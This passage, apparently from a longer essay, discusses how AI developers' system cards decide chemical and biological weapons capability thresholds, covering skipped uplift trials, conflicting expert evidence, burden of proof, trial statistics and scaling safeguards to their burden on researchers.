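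The July system card for Claude Opus 5 is an example. Anthropic ran only automated tests of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, with no uplift trial or expert red-teaming, because it judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to be stronger in this area. It conservatively treats Opus 5 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and applies the matching safeguards. It argues that once those are in place, working out whether the model has crossed that capability threshold is "less consequential".

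The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar argument. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its risk assessment. This value-of-information argument is sound as long as the safeguards work and the company would keep them whatever a trial found. But without trials, nobody learns how much the model helps people, which will matter if the safeguards fail or if another company releases a similar model without safeguards.

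The threshold for novel weapons is harder to handle this way. To cross it, a model must be able to replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June card that also covers Mythos 5, concludes that Mythos 5 fell short but calls this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 partly by comparing them with Mythos 5, so some of the doubt about Mythos 5 applies to them too.

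The evidence on Mythos 5.1 conflicted too. The model exceeded the company's markers of notable capability on two virology design tasks and scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.22. Seven of nine participants in a planning exercise said they could not have completed it without the model. But biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4. Two chemistry experts thought its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers also reported weak original ideas, overconfident estimates and errors only an expert would catch.

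Anthropic reasoned that a model with such weaknesses can't replace a leading specialist, however well it does on tests, so it did not average these results. It concluded that the model was below the threshold but still restricted access to biological research capabilities that could be misused.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion about the threshold. But the reviewers object that the decision relied on possibly fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic's card mentions no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. The second objection seems more serious. When a company combines conflicting evidence by judgement, outsiders can't repeat the calculation, so someone independent needs to see the underlying evidence.

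Other developers place the burden of proof differently. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon set their criteria before the study, and their full test required the model to exceed several of them at once. Amazon also added safeguards even when results only came close to the main threshold, which made its practice more cautious than its formal rule.

Reflection rated the effect of its open-weight model Beam on biological risk as "Limited" after comparing it with twelve other open models. Beam came first on the human pathogen test, tied for third on virology and came eighth on two other tests. It beat the human expert reference score on all four. "Limited" therefore means Beam adds little to what is already available, not that it is unlikely to help a novice.

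### Could anyone ever rule out the risk?

A critic could say that no model will ever meet a standard that requires ruling out uplift. No finite trial can exclude every possible uplift, and small trials can't exclude even a large one. Developers would then have to restrict useful biological research indefinitely, even if no one had shown that their models are dangerous.

The objection is strong when the trial is small. For example, a trial might have 100 people in each group and a 5% success rate without AI. One developer would adopt safeguards only if the trial found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Another would adopt them unless the trial ruled out a doubling of the success rate.

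| Rule | Chance of adopting safeguards if AI has no effect | Chance if AI doubles success |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the benefit is significant | 2.5% | About 25% |
| Unless the trial excludes a doubling | About 80% | 97.5% |

The first developer usually misses a real doubling, while the second usually restricts a harmless model. Both have the same data, and neither rule makes up for the trial being too small.

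"Cannot rule out" becomes a standard that a model can meet once the developer specifies how much uplift the evidence must rule out. For example, the developer could promise to relax a safeguard if a trial with 500 people in each group rules out a doubling of novices' success rate on an agreed task. That trial would be expensive, but the table of sample sizes above shows that an easier task could reduce each group to fewer than 100 people if AI has no effect. The promise would also need an expiry date, because it would apply only to models no more capable than the one in the trial.

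The amount of evidence needed to justify a safeguard should also depend on the burden it imposes. A classifier that blocks a few dangerous requests and rarely affects anyone else needs little evidence. Shutting legitimate researchers out of a whole area of biology needs considerably more, because they lose useful help while the restriction lasts. In the worked example, an 8% chance that the alarming study is right was enough to justify the less burdensome safeguard. The more burdensome one needed 74%, and a developer who imposes such a safeguard should be able to explain why the alarming study deserves so much weight.
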